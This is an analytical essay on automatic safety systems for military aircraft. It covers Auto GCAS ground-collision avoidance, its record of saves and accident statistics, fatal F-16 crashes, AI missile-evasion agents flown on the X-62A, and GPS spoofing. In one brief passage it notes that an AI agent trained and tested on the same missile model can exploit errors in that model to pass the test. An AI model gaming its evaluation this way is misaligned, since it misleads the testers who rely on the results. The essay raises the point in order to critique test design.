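Have Remy also differs from Auto GCAS in which part is unverified. In Auto GCAS it is the pilot, and the backup is simple and thoroughly checked. In Have Remy the backup is itself a neural network or something similarly complex, and the crew and the aircraft's safety limits had to protect against its errors. Those limits could stop an agent from overstressing the jet but gave no assurance that its escape would work. Auto GCAS establishes this with its terrain test before every recovery.

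Random variation in training also gives less assurance than the safety calculations in pursuit-evasion theory, which require an escape to work against every action within the adversary bound. Training on random samples typically rewards an agent for its average performance, which can be excellent even if the agent fails badly in a few parts of the range.

The flights also did not test whether the aircraft's sensors could detect a missile. Defense One reports that the warning was simulated, although the same article says that the AI "detected the missile". Nor did the flights test when the system should take over from a pilot who is busy with a mission, because the crew started each run from the tablet. Settling that question for Auto GCAS took a dedicated flight study.

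### The tests of 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, criticized the X-62A for not yet working with real sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. Non-cooperative adversaries presumably means opponents not bound by a test plan, since the aircraft had already fought a crewed F-16.

A program called HAVE HEAT addressed the first complaint in April 2026. An AI agent used a live infrared sensor to find another aircraft and steer the X-62A into position to attack it. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38, a two-seat jet trainer, in eight flights. Lockheed Martin (2026) presents the use of live sensor data instead of simulated target data as a main advance. It is one, because an infrared sensor can lose its target or mistake something else for it.

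In these flights, however, the AI was the pursuer, and the published accounts do not describe the T-38 as trying to escape, hide or shoot back. If it did none of these, it was no different from a friendly aircraft that the AI had to track, and the 27 successful intercepts would be weak evidence of how the AI would perform against a pilot who knows that an infrared sensor is searching for him.

The Test Pilot School ran a second program, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in the same month. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, it included safety software meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator. *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, attributes the software to 3Laws Robotics and calls this part of the program HAVE DREIDEL. The software is runtime assurance on a combat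 aircraft, but like Guardrails it enforces limits that people choose, and neither account mentions an opponent.

A third effort puts similar AI into standard F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida with a pilot aboard, who can switch between human and AI control. DARPA did not describe a fight, but it expects later tests with several aircraft at long range, where the opponent may be out of sight and the AI must rely on sensors that the enemy can jam or deceive. James Valpiani, the program manager at the time, said many hard questions remain about how well combat AI performs, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of war.

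The 2026 programs that described a safety layer did not mention an opponent. Only one program had a live target, and its description did not say that the target fought back. The Air Force may have done more in secret. It has good reason not to publish how its aircraft escape missiles, but outsiders therefore lack the evidence to support a comparison with Auto GCAS.

### What the Pentagon requires

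US policy already requires the missing kind of test. The Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, as well as weapons with less autonomy. It requires enough testing to give confidence that these weapons will work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. The 2023 revision added that those adversaries should be taking realistic and practicable countermeasures.

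The directive also requires a system to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Runtime assurance suits this second requirement well. A time limit and a boundary on a map change only when the operator changes them, and software can check them in flight much as Guardrails checked its altitude floor. The requirement about adversaries is different because a monitor can't confirm in flight that the enemy is behaving as the testers assumed. It can only detect when the enemy isn't, and by then it may be too late to escape.

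The rule on ending an engagement often provides a terminal safe condition for people on the ground, since a weapon that stops attacking can't hit the wrong target. It protects the aircraft much less, because the enemy can keep attacking and because asking an operator requires time and a working radio link.

An automatic escape that never fires a weapon would probably fall outside the directive's main concern, because it doesn't select or attack anything. The demand for adaptive adversaries is still a sensible standard for it. The directive also calls for retesting when developers change a system after its operational tests, which would be hard to reconcile with the overnight updates that Lockheed Martin presents as a strength of Have Remy. Fast updates would help against an enemy who changes tactics, but each one makes the earlier tests weaker evidence about the software that flies.

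### What a simulated enemy can establish

Flying a real aircraft in Have Remy exposed the agents to real delays, real g-forces and the small differences between a jet and its model. The flights are therefore reasonable evidence that an agent trained in simulation can handle a real F-16. But the missile was simulated throughout, so they don't show whether the agent could handle a real one.

An agent's failure to escape a simulated missile is more informative than its success. If the agent can't escape a simulated missile that is slower and less agile than the real one, it will almost certainly not escape the real one either. If it does escape, how much that shows depends on how closely the simulation matches the real missile, whose performance its owner keeps secret. Success is weaker evidence still when the agent is trained and tested on the same missile model, because it can learn to exploit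 an error in the model and pass the test that way.

Averages are misleading too. Suppose an agent faces missiles from ten launch positions and escapes 99 percent of the time from nine of them, but only 20 percent of the time from the tenth. If testers choose positions at random, they will measure a success rate of about 91 percent. An enemy who discovers the weak position and can get a launcher there will hit the aircraft four times out of five. For terrain, the average success rate over ordinary flying is close to what pilots will experience, because the location of mountains doesn't depend on where the software is weakest.

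A human opponent, like the F-16 pilot in ACE, can look for weak positions and try things that no programmer thought of. That makes a crewed opponent a much better test than a scripted one, but the pilot still flies a familiar aircraft under safety rules, starts from positions that the testers choose, and may get only a few attempts. A more revealing test would give a team of attackers a copy of the escape software, months to study it, and the freedom to choose when to fire, how many missiles to use and whether to send decoys first. Testers could then publish the hit rate for each round. If it rose from 10 percent in the first round to 40 percent in the fifth, the early rate would have been low mostly because the attackers were inexperienced.

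Such a team could run most of its attacks in simulation and use the flights to check the worst ones. It could also test false warnings, which the published accounts of Have Remy do not mention. A real ground crew can provoke an escape by pointing a guidance radar at an aircraft without launching anything. A test in which a missile follows every warning would count that escape as a success.

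## What the record of saves shows

Pilots have lost consciousness or become disoriented in service, and in some of those cases Auto GCAS flew the aircraft clear of the ground. Unlike test dives, these dives were unplanned. An event counts as a save when investigators judge that the automatic recovery prevented a crash. The public list of saves is the best evidence that the system works outside a test range, but it is weaker evidence of how often it works.

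### Thirteen pilots in twelve aircraft

Auto GCAS was working by the early 1990s, but the program then stopped for years, partly because of bad statistics. Shapiro reports that the decision to stop rested on a study of disoriented pilots flying into terrain. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the program in 2003, found the study unusable because it counted accidents without the flying hours in which they had happened. Mapes rechecked the accident reports, obtained the hours, and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots were incapacitated or reacted too late, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He estimated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft.

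The laboratory's testing ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, dates the first installations on operational F-16s to 2013, although most accounts put the start of service in autumn 2014.

The totals since then come from announcements and fact sheets, several of them undated. AFRL's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology (ACAT)* seems to date from about 2018, because it describes tests in 2018 as still to come. Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019) gave only a count of pilots, and Defence Blog carried a company statement from May 2020. AFRL published a new total after a save in July 2020, and a higher one in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which is undated. The highest F-16 total is on an undated Lockheed Martin web page.

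| Date of the count | Pilots saved | Aircraft saved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 4 | 4 | Thuloweit; Shapiro |
| About 2018 | 8 | 7 | AFRL |
| July 2019 | 8 | Not given | Lockheed Martin |
| May 2020 | 10 | 9 | Defence Blog |
| After July 2020 | 11 | 10 | AFRL |
| Undated | 12 | 11 | AFRL |
| Undated | 13 | 12 | Lockheed Martin |

Since about 2018, wherever the numbers of pilots and aircraft saved are both known, there is one more pilot than aircraft, probably because one of the saved F-16s was a two-seater with both seats occupied.

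AFRL counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved but doesn't say that all the aircraft were F-16s. Adding one F-22 save from 2020 to the previous total of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots would give the same numbers. The highest total may also be out of date. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), in 2022 the Air Force was already crediting the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. That total is current only if Auto GCAS has saved no F-16 since then.

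The 13 pilots saved can't be counted as 13 deaths prevented, because some would have ejected. In 2016, Shapiro reported an Air Force forecast that the system would save 14 or more aircraft and 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16, which implies about 0.7 deaths per crash. At that ratio, the 12 aircraft saved represent between eight and nine lives, which is still below the forecast of 10. The ratio may be too low for this group, because an unconscious pilot can't eject.

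### The other fleets

Auto GCAS reached the Air Force's F-35As in 2019, seven years earlier than planned. The F-35 program office expected it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. Asia Times reported in 2020 that the system had not yet saved an F-35A, although 92 percent of those in the Air Force and Air National Guard had software capable of running it by 28 July. A year without a save is unsurprising, because if the 26 collisions were spread evenly over fifty years, about six years in ten would pass without one.

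By 2022 the system was on every active F-22, nearly every Air Force F-35A and roughly two-thirds of F-16s, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The remaining F-16s were probably the older ones with analog flight control computers, which made up about a third of the fleet. Lockheed Martin had expected those to get the system in 2020.

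The US Navy started much later. In the defense policy act for fiscal 2019, Congress asked it to improve the safety of its F/A-18s, but Aviation Week reports that little followed until 2025. The Navy then requested $18 million for the work and said in its budget documents that Auto GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 accidents over the previous two decades. In November 2025 it began looking for software for the Super Hornet and its electronic warfare version, the Growler. The House draft of the next defense policy act gave the Navy until March 2026 to explain how it would buy the system.

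The Navy now has two installation programs. Briggs (2026) describes ATAWS, the system for the older Hornets, as ready for the fleet, and the Navy had planned to introduce it that year. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would also begin installing Auto GCAS on Super Hornets and Growlers. These aircraft have no record of saves yet.

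### Three dives in the F-22

Counting an event as a save means judging what would have happened without the system, and competent people can disagree. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite. Popular Science obtained summaries of all three events from the Safety Center.

On 6 December 2016, the pilot of an F-22 from Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida failed to notice that the nose had dropped in a turn over the Gulf of Mexico. A warning sounded at 1,540 feet, when the aircraft was descending at an indicated 9,400 feet per minute. The pilot pulled out without an automatic recovery and got no lower than 1,430 feet.

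In June 2020 an F-22 pilot flying in cloud over Alaska was concentrating on a display. The aircraft rolled to 135 degrees of bank, and its nose kept falling. The system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 miles per hour, and the recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground.

On 2 March 2021 an F-22 pilot practicing dogfighting over the Pacific lost sight of the other aircraft and, while searching for it, let the F-22 dive towards the water. The system took over at 4,520 feet, with the nose 42 degrees down and the F-22 moving at about 800 miles per hour. The F-22 reached its lowest point at 1,730 feet.

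Both organizations count the Alaska event, and the disagreement over the other two is mostly between two parts of the Pentagon. Lockheed Martin told Popular Science that its lower total followed the judgment of a Defense Department safety office, which had studied the reports on all three events, interviewed the pilots and accepted only the one in Alaska. The Safety Center and the F-22 program office had reviewed the same events and accepted all three.

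The design of the F-22's software makes the disagreement hard to settle. The F-16's software calculates from the terrain how late a recovery can start. The F-22's pilot instead sets a fixed minimum altitude, which Lockheed Martin calls a "line in the sky". The software can therefore start a recovery when the aircraft is about to drop below that altitude, even if the pilot still has time to avoid the ground. Lockheed Martin added that it had too little data from this algorithm to do the analysis it normally performs on F-16 recoveries. The Safety Center agrees that the F-22's design leaves more room for interpretation.

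The Gulf event is the weakest of the three. Auto GCAS gave a warning, but the pilot flew the recovery, so the event doesn't meet the usual definition of a save. The Safety Center reasoned that without the warning the pilot would probably have gone below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water, but only hitting the water would have been a crash.

The published numbers also don't fit together well. A descent of 9,400 feet per minute is 157 feet per second, and the aircraft went only 110 feet lower after the warning. If the pilot had taken half a second to react, the aircraft would have had about 30 feet left to stop its descent, which would have required more than 12 g. Either the figures come from slightly different moments, or the pilot was already pulling up when the warning sounded, in which case the warning may have made little difference.

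The Pacific event is a stronger case because the software flew the recovery. At that speed and angle, the aircraft was losing about 785 feet per second, so its lowest altitude of 1,730 feet left a margin of about 2.2 seconds. A pilot who looked back at the instruments within two seconds and pulled equally hard might just have avoided the water. But the Alaska pilot had about 3 seconds or more by the same rough calculation, and everyone accepts that event as a save, so the remaining time can't explain the difference. The pilot's condition may have mattered more, because a disoriented pilot in cloud is less likely to notice a dive than one who is looking around in clear air.

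### Where 98 percent comes from

The best-known statistic about Auto GCAS, which AFRL still uses, is that the system can prevent 98 percent of the crashes it was designed for. The figure is much older than any of the saves. In *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes*, Cragg attributes it to Mark Skoog, NASA's test director, who explained in 2009 that it came from a 1998 evaluation of the F-16 system. Skoog's team had reviewed the F-16's past accidents with the Air Force Safety Center and worked out which ones the system would have prevented.

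This method is reasonable for terrain because the hill is still there and the pilot's mistakes are on record. Engineers can reconstruct an old accident, add the automatic recovery and calculate whether the aircraft would have cleared the hill. But the result is an estimate of what the system could have done, made 16 years before it entered service. It doesn't measure what happened afterwards, and it assumes that the system would have been on the aircraft, switched on and working.

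Skoog also said that the team had based its test program on the same accident history, so the developers were partly evaluating the system on problems they had designed it to solve. Pilots continue to fly into the ground for the same few reasons, which makes this a less serious flaw than it would be if future accidents were very different. The size of the sample is a bigger concern. If the review covered 50 crashes, for example, 98 percent would mean that the system failed to prevent one of them, and a second failure would have reduced the figure to 96 percent.

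The 98 percent figure has been applied to different categories over the years. Skoog applied it to all the accidents the F-16 had encountered, which can't be literally right, because an automatic pull-up doesn't prevent engine failures. A short item in Air & Space Forces Magazine, published before the system entered service, said officials hoped for a 98 percent reduction in the risk of controlled flight into terrain. AFRL's fact sheet from about 2018 applied the figure to deaths from flying into terrain, disorientation and loss of consciousness. The laboratory's later page applies it only to deaths from flying into terrain. The later versions don't seem to be based on any new study.

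### Two decades of F-16 accidents

Accident statistics might show whether the system has worked as promised. The Air Force Safety Center's yearly table for the F-16 includes Class A mishaps, the most serious accidents, which kill someone, destroy an aircraft or cost more than a set amount. Fiscal 2015 was the changeover year, so the simplest comparison uses the ten years on either side of it.

| | Fiscal 2005–14 | Fiscal 2016–25 |
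|---|---|---|
| Class A mishaps | 49 | 27 |
| Aircraft destroyed | 33 | 19 |
| Pilot deaths | 7 | 3 |

All of these figures fell by around half, which is encouraging, but ten deaths are too few to prove much. If the risk had not changed and the fleet had flown the same hours in both decades, each death would have been equally likely to occur in either one, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would happen about 34 percent of the time.

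The fall in Class A mishaps looks more convincing. On the same assumptions, a split as uneven as 49 to 27 would happen less than 2 percent of the time. But the Air Force has retired many F-16s since 2005, so the fleet probably flew fewer hours in the later decade. If it flew 30 percent fewer, an unchanged accident rate would have produced about 34 Class A mishaps. A drop from 34 to 27 could easily happen by chance.

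The table also covers every cause of accident, including engine failures and mid-air collisions, which Auto GCAS does not prevent. If AFRL's figures are right, the system should prevent 98 percent of the three-quarters of deaths that come from hitting the ground. With the system on two-thirds of the fleet, that would cut all deaths roughly in half, from 7 to between 3 and 4. The actual number was 3, which matches the claim closely, but there would have been about a 17 percent chance of 3 or fewer deaths even if the system had no effect.

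Crashes into terrain would be a better basis for comparison. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports 34 such crashes in Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year, with 24 deaths. At that rate, two-thirds of the fleet would have had about 14 crashes in the eight years to 2022. The Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with 12 F-16 saves by then, so the system seems to have prevented nearly all the expected crashes.

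That agreement is probably too good. F-16 deaths had already fallen a lot before Auto GCAS arrived. Terrain crashes alone killed 1.8 people a year between 1992 and 2004, but from fiscal 2005 to 2014 all causes together killed 0.7 pilots a year. The later decade is a fairer baseline and implies far fewer terrain crashes, but how many depends on what share of losses come from hitting the ground, which is disputed. Lockheed Martin puts controlled flight into terrain at 26 percent of aircraft losses, whereas AFRL attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions.

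If half of the 33 aircraft destroyed between 2005 and 2014 hit the ground, the equipped part of the fleet would have had about 9 such crashes in eight years without the system. If 26 percent did, it would have had fewer than 5. Twelve saves are compatible with 9 expected crashes, since small counts vary widely by chance, but they are hard to reconcile with 5 unless flying had become more dangerous or some of the saved pilots would have recovered without help.

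A much better test would compare equipped and unequipped aircraft over the same years, dividing each group's terrain crashes by its flying hours. The F-16 fleet has allowed this comparison since 2014 because about a third of it lacked the system for years. The two groups would not match exactly, since different units fly the older jets, but Griffin and colleagues found that pilots' experience did not predict who would crash. The Navy will be able to make the same comparison while it equips its Super Hornets if it records both groups' flying hours from the start.

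### What a list of saves leaves out

The two missing denominators are flying hours and the number of times a pilot needed saving. A list of saves can't be used to work out the second, because it omits the crashes that the system failed to prevent. A list of 12 saves could mean that Auto GCAS rescued all 12 F-16s that needed it, or that 18 needed it and six crashed, which would be a success rate of 67 percent.

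Even if the 11 aircraft in AFRL's later count were the only ones that ever needed saving, that perfect record would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the system's success rate is above about 76 percent. This calculation assumes the cases are independent and comparable trials. A system with a true success rate of 76 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 11 times in a row, since 0.76 to the 11th power is about 0.05. A twelfth success would raise that minimum to about 78 percent. Showing a rate above 98 percent with the same confidence would take 149 successes without a failure, or about a century at the F-16's average of one and a half saves a year.

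The 1,670 fly-ups in testing are a far larger sample, and the absence of failures puts the failure rate below about 0.2 percent at the same level of confidence. But the test team chose the dive and made sure before each run that the system was on and working, so the tests measured how reliably the recovery works once the system is ready to act. In service, a pilot also needs the system to be installed, switched on, supplied with a good map and position, and outside the conditions in which it stands down. If all of these conditions hold 90 percent of the time, even a flawless recovery maneuver saves only 90 percent of the pilots who need it.

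Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot who works for AFRL, said that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's newer F-16s. He may be right, but his claim is about how many equipped aircraft still hit the ground, so the evidence for it is in the accident reports, not the list of saves.

### What one recorded dive can establish

Investigators know much more about an F-16 save than that it succeeded, which is all this criticism takes into account. The aircraft records its height, speed and attitude, and the head-up display tape shows what the pilot saw and did. From these, engineers can calculate where the aircraft would have gone without the recovery. If that path hits the ground, they can be sure that the recovery prevented a crash in that case, without needing data from many more saves.

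The calculation is most convincing when the pilot was unconscious, as over Arizona in 2016. The Aviationist gives the average incapacitation from g-forces as 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. A pilot in that state, in a steep dive with two or three seconds left to pull out, would almost certainly crash without the system. The case of a distracted pilot is harder to judge because he could look up at any moment, and no recording shows what he would have noticed a second later.

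Investigators could express this as a probability for each save. Suppose six of the 12 F-16 pilots had a 2 percent chance of recovering unaided, and the other six had a 30 percent chance. The expected number of crashes prevented is then 6 × 0.98 + 6 × 0.70, or about 10. These probabilities are invented, but the conclusion that the system has prevented crashes hardly depends on them. Even if each pilot had a 50 percent chance of recovering unaided, the chance that all 12 would have recovered is 1 in 4,096.

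The saves are close to conclusive evidence that Auto GCAS has prevented real crashes, probably most of the ones credited to it. They justify the cost of the system and show that it works outside tests. But even good recordings of the saves can't establish the success rate, because they don't show how many times the system failed.

### More saves and a different hazard

More saves would gradually improve the estimate of how reliably the system avoids terrain. They would also add to the evidence that the navigation, the flight computer and the coupler work in ordinary service, and a system for escaping missiles could reuse some of those parts. But they would not show whether the escape would succeed against an enemy, because none of the saves involved an enemy deciding when to fire.

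Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, who commanded the squadron that tested Auto GCAS, told Thuloweit in 2016 that it had saved pilots "in training and combat". This is good evidence that the system can keep pilots from hitting the ground while they are occupied with fighting, but nothing in the account suggests that an enemy was trying to defeat the software.

A list of escapes from real missiles would be more relevant than the terrain list, but an enemy, unlike terrain, could learn from each escape. Suppose an automatic system escaped 11 missiles out of 11. The figure of 76 percent assumes that the twelfth attack resembles the earlier ones. By then the enemy might have 11 radar recordings showing when the escape began, which way the aircraft turned and how hard it pulled. The next crew could use them to fire a second missile at the place where the turn usually ends. If that tactic worked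 half the time, the aircraft's chance of escaping would be 50 percent.

The enemy also controls the number of trials. After 11 misses it might stop firing until it had a better way to attack, so the record would stay perfect for months while the real chance of escape fell. Analysts would also have to work out which missiles the automatic maneuver had defeated and which would have failed or missed anyway. The same problem already makes wartime interception counts hard to trust. To predict how well the system would do next, analysts would need results from attacks by an enemy who had studied the earlier escapes, and those results would be out of date once the enemy had studied them too.

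## Fatal losses and failed navigation

Accident reports are the obvious place to look for crashes, which a list of saves omits. Five pilots died in US Air Force F-16s between September 2014, when AFRL's count of saves begins, and September 2025. The fleet received the system in stages, so the date of a crash doesn't show whether the aircraft had it. According to an undated Lockheed Martin page, more than 600 of the newer Block 40 and Block 50 F-16s had the system when the older Block 30 jets had yet to receive it.

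| Crash | What happened | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, 6 November 2014 | Pilot became disoriented during intercept training | Status not established |
| Middle East, 1 December 2014 | Pilot descended into the ground without noticing, on a night approach | Installed and working, but inactive by design |
| Nevada, 4 April 2018 | Pilot lost consciousness while practicing an air display | Status not established |
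| South Carolina, 30 June 2020 | Landing gear damage, then a failed ejection | Status not established, but it could not have helped |
| Michigan, 8 December 2020 | Pilot became disoriented at night in bad weather | Status not established |

An F-16 also collided with a light aircraft over South Carolina in July 2015. The two people in the light aircraft died, and the F-16 pilot ejected. Because this was a midair collision, it is not evidence of how well a terrain system works.

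None of these is a documented case in which Auto GCAS was active and failed. The evidence is thin, though, because the system's status is known for only one of the four crashes in which a pilot flew into the ground or the sea. The 12 F-16 saves are 12 of 16 cases if all three aircraft of unknown status had the system, and 12 of 13 if none did. The one loss in the second case is the crash where the system was inactive by design. Any crash in which the pilot ejected just before hitting the ground would lower both figures.

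### The landing gear handle

The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash of 1 December 2014 describes a combat mission cut short when the wingman's landing gear door malfunctioned after takeoff. The two F-16 pilots burned off fuel near their base and turned back, planning to switch to spare jets. It was before dawn and extremely dark. The lead pilot lowered his landing gear at about 5,200 feet above sea level and kept descending behind his wingman.

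The pilot descended the last 1,320 feet to the desert in 32 seconds without noticing. Six seconds before impact he was on the radio, asking whether his wingman was receiving the signal that guides aircraft to the runway. He pulled 4 g in the last second, but the jet hit level ground 9.5 nautical miles short of the runway.

The flight recorder showed that every ground avoidance system was working normally. But lowering the gear handle had disabled Auto GCAS, two other ground-avoidance functions and the spoken "altitude, altitude" warning. The only remaining warning was a flashing "AL 2000" in a corner of the head-up display, which meant that the jet was less than 2,000 feet above the ground. The board attributed the crash to the pilot's unrecognized descent, and named his earlier decision to fly 1,000 feet below the minimum altitude as a contributing factor.

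Recovery would have been physically easier in this crash than in the dive over Arizona. The jet was sinking at about 45 feet per second. A 4 g pull leaves about 3 g, after gravity, to stop the descent. Once the jet reaches the full 4 g, stopping takes roughly half a second and 10 feet. An automatic recovery that began two seconds before impact would very probably have worked.

Disabling Auto GCAS for landing makes sense, but the gear handle is a crude sign of an imminent landing. On a typical three-degree approach, an aircraft 9.5 nautical miles out is still about 3,000 feet above the runway. A rule that used the runway's location could have distinguished this descent from a normal one, and terrain warnings on airliners already use such rules. With such a rule, Auto GCAS would need a runway database, depend more on an accurate position, and run some risk of a sudden pull-up just before touchdown.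 Under "do no harm", that last risk matters more than the crashes a finer rule might prevent.

### Crashes of unknown status

The Gulf crash happened less than four weeks earlier and looks like the kind of accident Auto GCAS was built to prevent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spatial Disorientation Led to Fatal F-16 Crash*, Matthew LaCourse, a civilian pilot and retired lieutenant colonel, was practicing intercepts with another fighter. Hard maneuvers disturbed the fluid in his inner ear, which gave him a false sense of his bank and pitch, and he lost sight of his flight lead. The article doesn't mention Auto GCAS. The system had been in service for about two months, so many F-16s would not have had it yet, but that doesn't establish whether this jet did.

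The Nevada crash killed a pilot from the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* explains that he had flown upside down for about 22 seconds, which lowers the heart rate and widens the blood vessels. This left him badly prepared for the 8.56 g he reached when he then pulled through the second half of a loop. He lost consciousness for about five seconds and began to move the controls again one second before impact.

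Judging by the report's data, a working Auto GCAS would have had time to act, though not much. When he stopped flying the jet, it was about 3,510 feet above the ground, with its nose 68 degrees down, and falling at 642 feet per second. At that dive angle, the Air Force's recovery procedures require at least 2,300 feet. The jet passed that height a little under two seconds after he lost consciousness.

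The report does not mention Auto GCAS, so it does not support a conclusion about the system's role in the crash. The aircraft was an F-16CM, a version that received the system elsewhere in the fleet, and it crashed more than three years after the system entered service. The system may therefore have been on board and failed. It is at least as plausible that the team flew without it or had it switched off, because display flying involves passes at about 300 feet and intentional steep dives.

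Auto GCAS, whatever its status, could not have helped in the South Carolina crash, because the aircraft was already on the runway. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that First Lieutenant David Schmitz was trying to land with damaged landing gear by catching a cable on the runway. The tailhook missed the cable and the left wing struck the runway. Schmitz ejected at about 120 knots, well within the seat's limits, but the parachute never opened.

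### The Michigan crash

On the night of 8 December 2020, Captain Durwood Jones of the Wisconsin Air National Guard took off from Truax Field with a wingman to practice a scramble, the rapid launch of fighters to meet an unknown aircraft. A Civil Air Patrol aircraft was supposed to act as the target, but its flight was canceled because of poor weather near Green Bay. The two pilots, both wearing night-vision goggles, flew their F-16s on a backup plan that relied on instruments.

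Shortly after takeoff, Jones's satellite navigation degraded because the receiver had no satellite tracking data. According to Air Combat Command's official summary, *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*, he tried to fix this with an in-flight alignment of the inertial navigation system. Inertial navigation works out position by adding up the aircraft's own measured accelerations and rotations, and an alignment gives it a fresh starting point. While he worked on the alignment, his wingman took over the lead.

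The jets then flew into cloud. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investigation* reports that the wingman asked whether Jones could see him and that Jones answered "blind", the standard call for having lost sight of a friendly aircraft. The two pilots agreed on separate heights and positions to avoid colliding. Jones's jet then repeatedly changed heading, height and attitude. The jet ended up pointing straight down, at 135 degrees of right bank and 600 knots, and hit a forest on Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Jones did not try to eject.

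The impact left investigators no physical evidence to analyze, so they relied on interviews, radar data and radio recordings. They attributed the crash to Jones's failure to recover from spatial disorientation, brought on by the weather, the darkness, the goggles, the aircraft's position and speed, and an incomplete scan of his instruments. They named his fixation on a minor system problem and the degraded satellite navigation as contributing factors.

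Neither account mentions Auto GCAS, and the aircraft's type doesn't show whether it had the system. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 245458* lists the jet as a Block 30, one of the older F-16s built with analog flight control computers. Woodard (2013), in *Collision avoidance technology expands to F-16 aircraft*, describes how AFRL researchers added digital cards to those computers so they could run Auto GCAS. Lockheed Martin expected to field it on the Block 30s in 2020, the year of the crash. Jones's jet could have received it that autumn or still been months from getting it.

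That leaves three explanations. The jet may not have had Auto GCAS, the navigation trouble may have disabled it, or it may have been available and failed to act. The second is a reasonable guess if the system was installed, because Auto GCAS depends on the inertial unit that Jones was realigning. The published findings don't confirm the second explanation, and nothing in them supports the third. The crash should not count as a failure of Auto GCAS. There is also no sign that anyone interfered with the satellite signal.

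Jones was looking at a navigation fault when he should have been flying the aircraft. The crash shows that such a fault can help cause the kind of accident a terrain system is meant to prevent.

### When protection and instruments fail together

An F-16 crash near Osan Air Base in South Korea in May 2023 gives firmer evidence of how Auto GCAS itself can fail. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the flight as routine training during an exercise. Eleven seconds after takeoff, the jet suffered a partial electrical failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in less than 30 seconds the pilot lost several essential systems, including Auto GCAS and the inertial navigation that shows heading and the horizon. The pilot ejected and survived. This aircraft certainly had Auto GCAS, and one fault disabled both it and the instruments a pilot needs to manage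 without it.

Backups reduce this risk but can also fail. In December 2023 another F-16 crashed off the Korean coast after the unit that combines satellite and inertial navigation failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that the backup also failed, in poor weather. That pilot ejected safely as well.

These cases suggest that Auto GCAS can be missing for a larger share of emergencies than of flying time, because the navigation faults that make it stand down can also disorient pilots. If navigation were unavailable for 1 percent of flying time and pilots got into trouble independently of it, the system would be missing for only 1 percent of emergencies. If a navigation fault made disorientation twenty times as likely, that 1 percent of flying time would produce about 17 percent of emergencies, and the system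 would be missing for all of them. The factor of twenty is invented, but the Michigan findings suggest that the true factor is above one.

### To act or stand down

Should the system then act on doubtful data? The answer depends on what kind of data is in doubt. Let p be the probability that a request for a recovery is false, q the probability that the pilot will crash without help if it is genuine, and r the probability that a recovery flown on false data causes a crash of its own. If a genuine recovery always works, acting leads to fewer crashes when

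(1 − p) × q > p × r

This example assumes q is 0.5. If only the position data are wrong and the aircraft is high above the ground, an unnecessary pull-up is mostly a nuisance, and r might be 0.02. Acting is then better until 96 percent of requests are false. If the attitude data are wrong, the recovery maneuver could fly the jet into the ground, so r is close to 1, and acting is better only while fewer than a third of requests are false.

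The "do no harm" rule is stricter than this sum, because it keeps the system inactive even if acting would save more pilots than it killed. The rule can be defended on practical grounds as well as on principle, because the sum covers only a single event. A pilot who has experienced a false fly-up may switch the system off for every later flight, including those on which the navigation works.

The rule works well when faults are rare and accidental. Its drawbacks grow as navigation becomes doubtful more often, and since 2023 the cause has often been deliberate interference.

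### False terrain warnings on airliners

Airliners carry a terrain warning system that, like Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, but it leaves the recovery to the crew. Many of these systems get position and height partly from satellite signals. Interference with those signals near war zones has exposed the systems to conditions their designers did not plan for.

*Jamming* removes the satellite position, while *spoofing* supplies a false one. A receiver that has lost its position can usually report the loss, and the terrain system can stand down or use another source. A spoofed receiver may keep reporting a precise but wrong position. If that position puts an airliner inside a mountain range, the crew may hear "pull up" while cruising at 35,000 feet, higher than any mountain. If it puts the aircraft over a plain when there is a ridge ahead, the crew may hear no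 warning. Crews report false warnings because they notice them, so reports probably understate how often warnings are missed.

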